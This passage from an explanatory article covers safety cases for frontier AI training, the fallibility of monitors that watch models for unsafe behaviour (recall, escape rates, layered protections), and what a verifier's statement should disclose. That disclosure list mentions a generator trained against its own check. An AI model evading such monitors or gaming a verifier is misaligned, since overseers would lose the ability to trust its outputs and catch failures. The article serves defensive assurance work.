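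Developers have also begun to borrow the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

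OpenAI treats its monitors as fallible. The November post describes measuring how reliably they detect unsafe behaviour, and using several layers of protection to rely less on any one of them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall. Recall is one minus the escape rate, so "high recall" becomes an error bound only when a developer adds a figure, a confidence level and a description of the sample. Without evidence that the layers fail independently, together they guarantee no more than the best one does.

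### What a verifier's statement should disclose

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* proposes an "assurance card" to accompany a check's results, and gives an example of careful wording. A certificate can prove that the weighted coverage of a "claim graph" is exactly 82.3%, but only for the graph that a model produced from the text. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's version and settings, both error rates, the share of invalid responses and the results of deliberate attacks. Together with the problems above, these proposals suggest that a verifier's statement should give:

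- the exact property that acceptance claims, and any broader property that users might wrongly assume
- every step that affects the verdict, which of them use a trained model, and what share of wrong outputs reaches those steps
- the class of the check and the basis for it: a proof, a proved limit on random error, or a measurement
- for an exact check, the software versions, axioms and other assumptions that the proof depends on
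- for a measured check, the number of outputs labelled and errors found, the confidence limit, the denominator, the date, and who did the labelling
- the false reject rate, how often the check gives no verdict, and what the system does then
- how many retries the system allows, whether anyone trained the generator against the check, and which changes require a new measurement

For the judge in the opening example, the statement could be short: "This is a model-based check of whether answers agree with the refund policy, and a language model decides every verdict. In May, two people labelled 3,000 randomly chosen accepted answers and found 3 wrong, so we are 95% confident that at most 0.26% of accepted answers were wrong. The check rejected 4% of correct answers. The system tries each question at most twice, and nobody has trained the generator against this judge. We will measure again if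 the generator, the judge or the policy changes."
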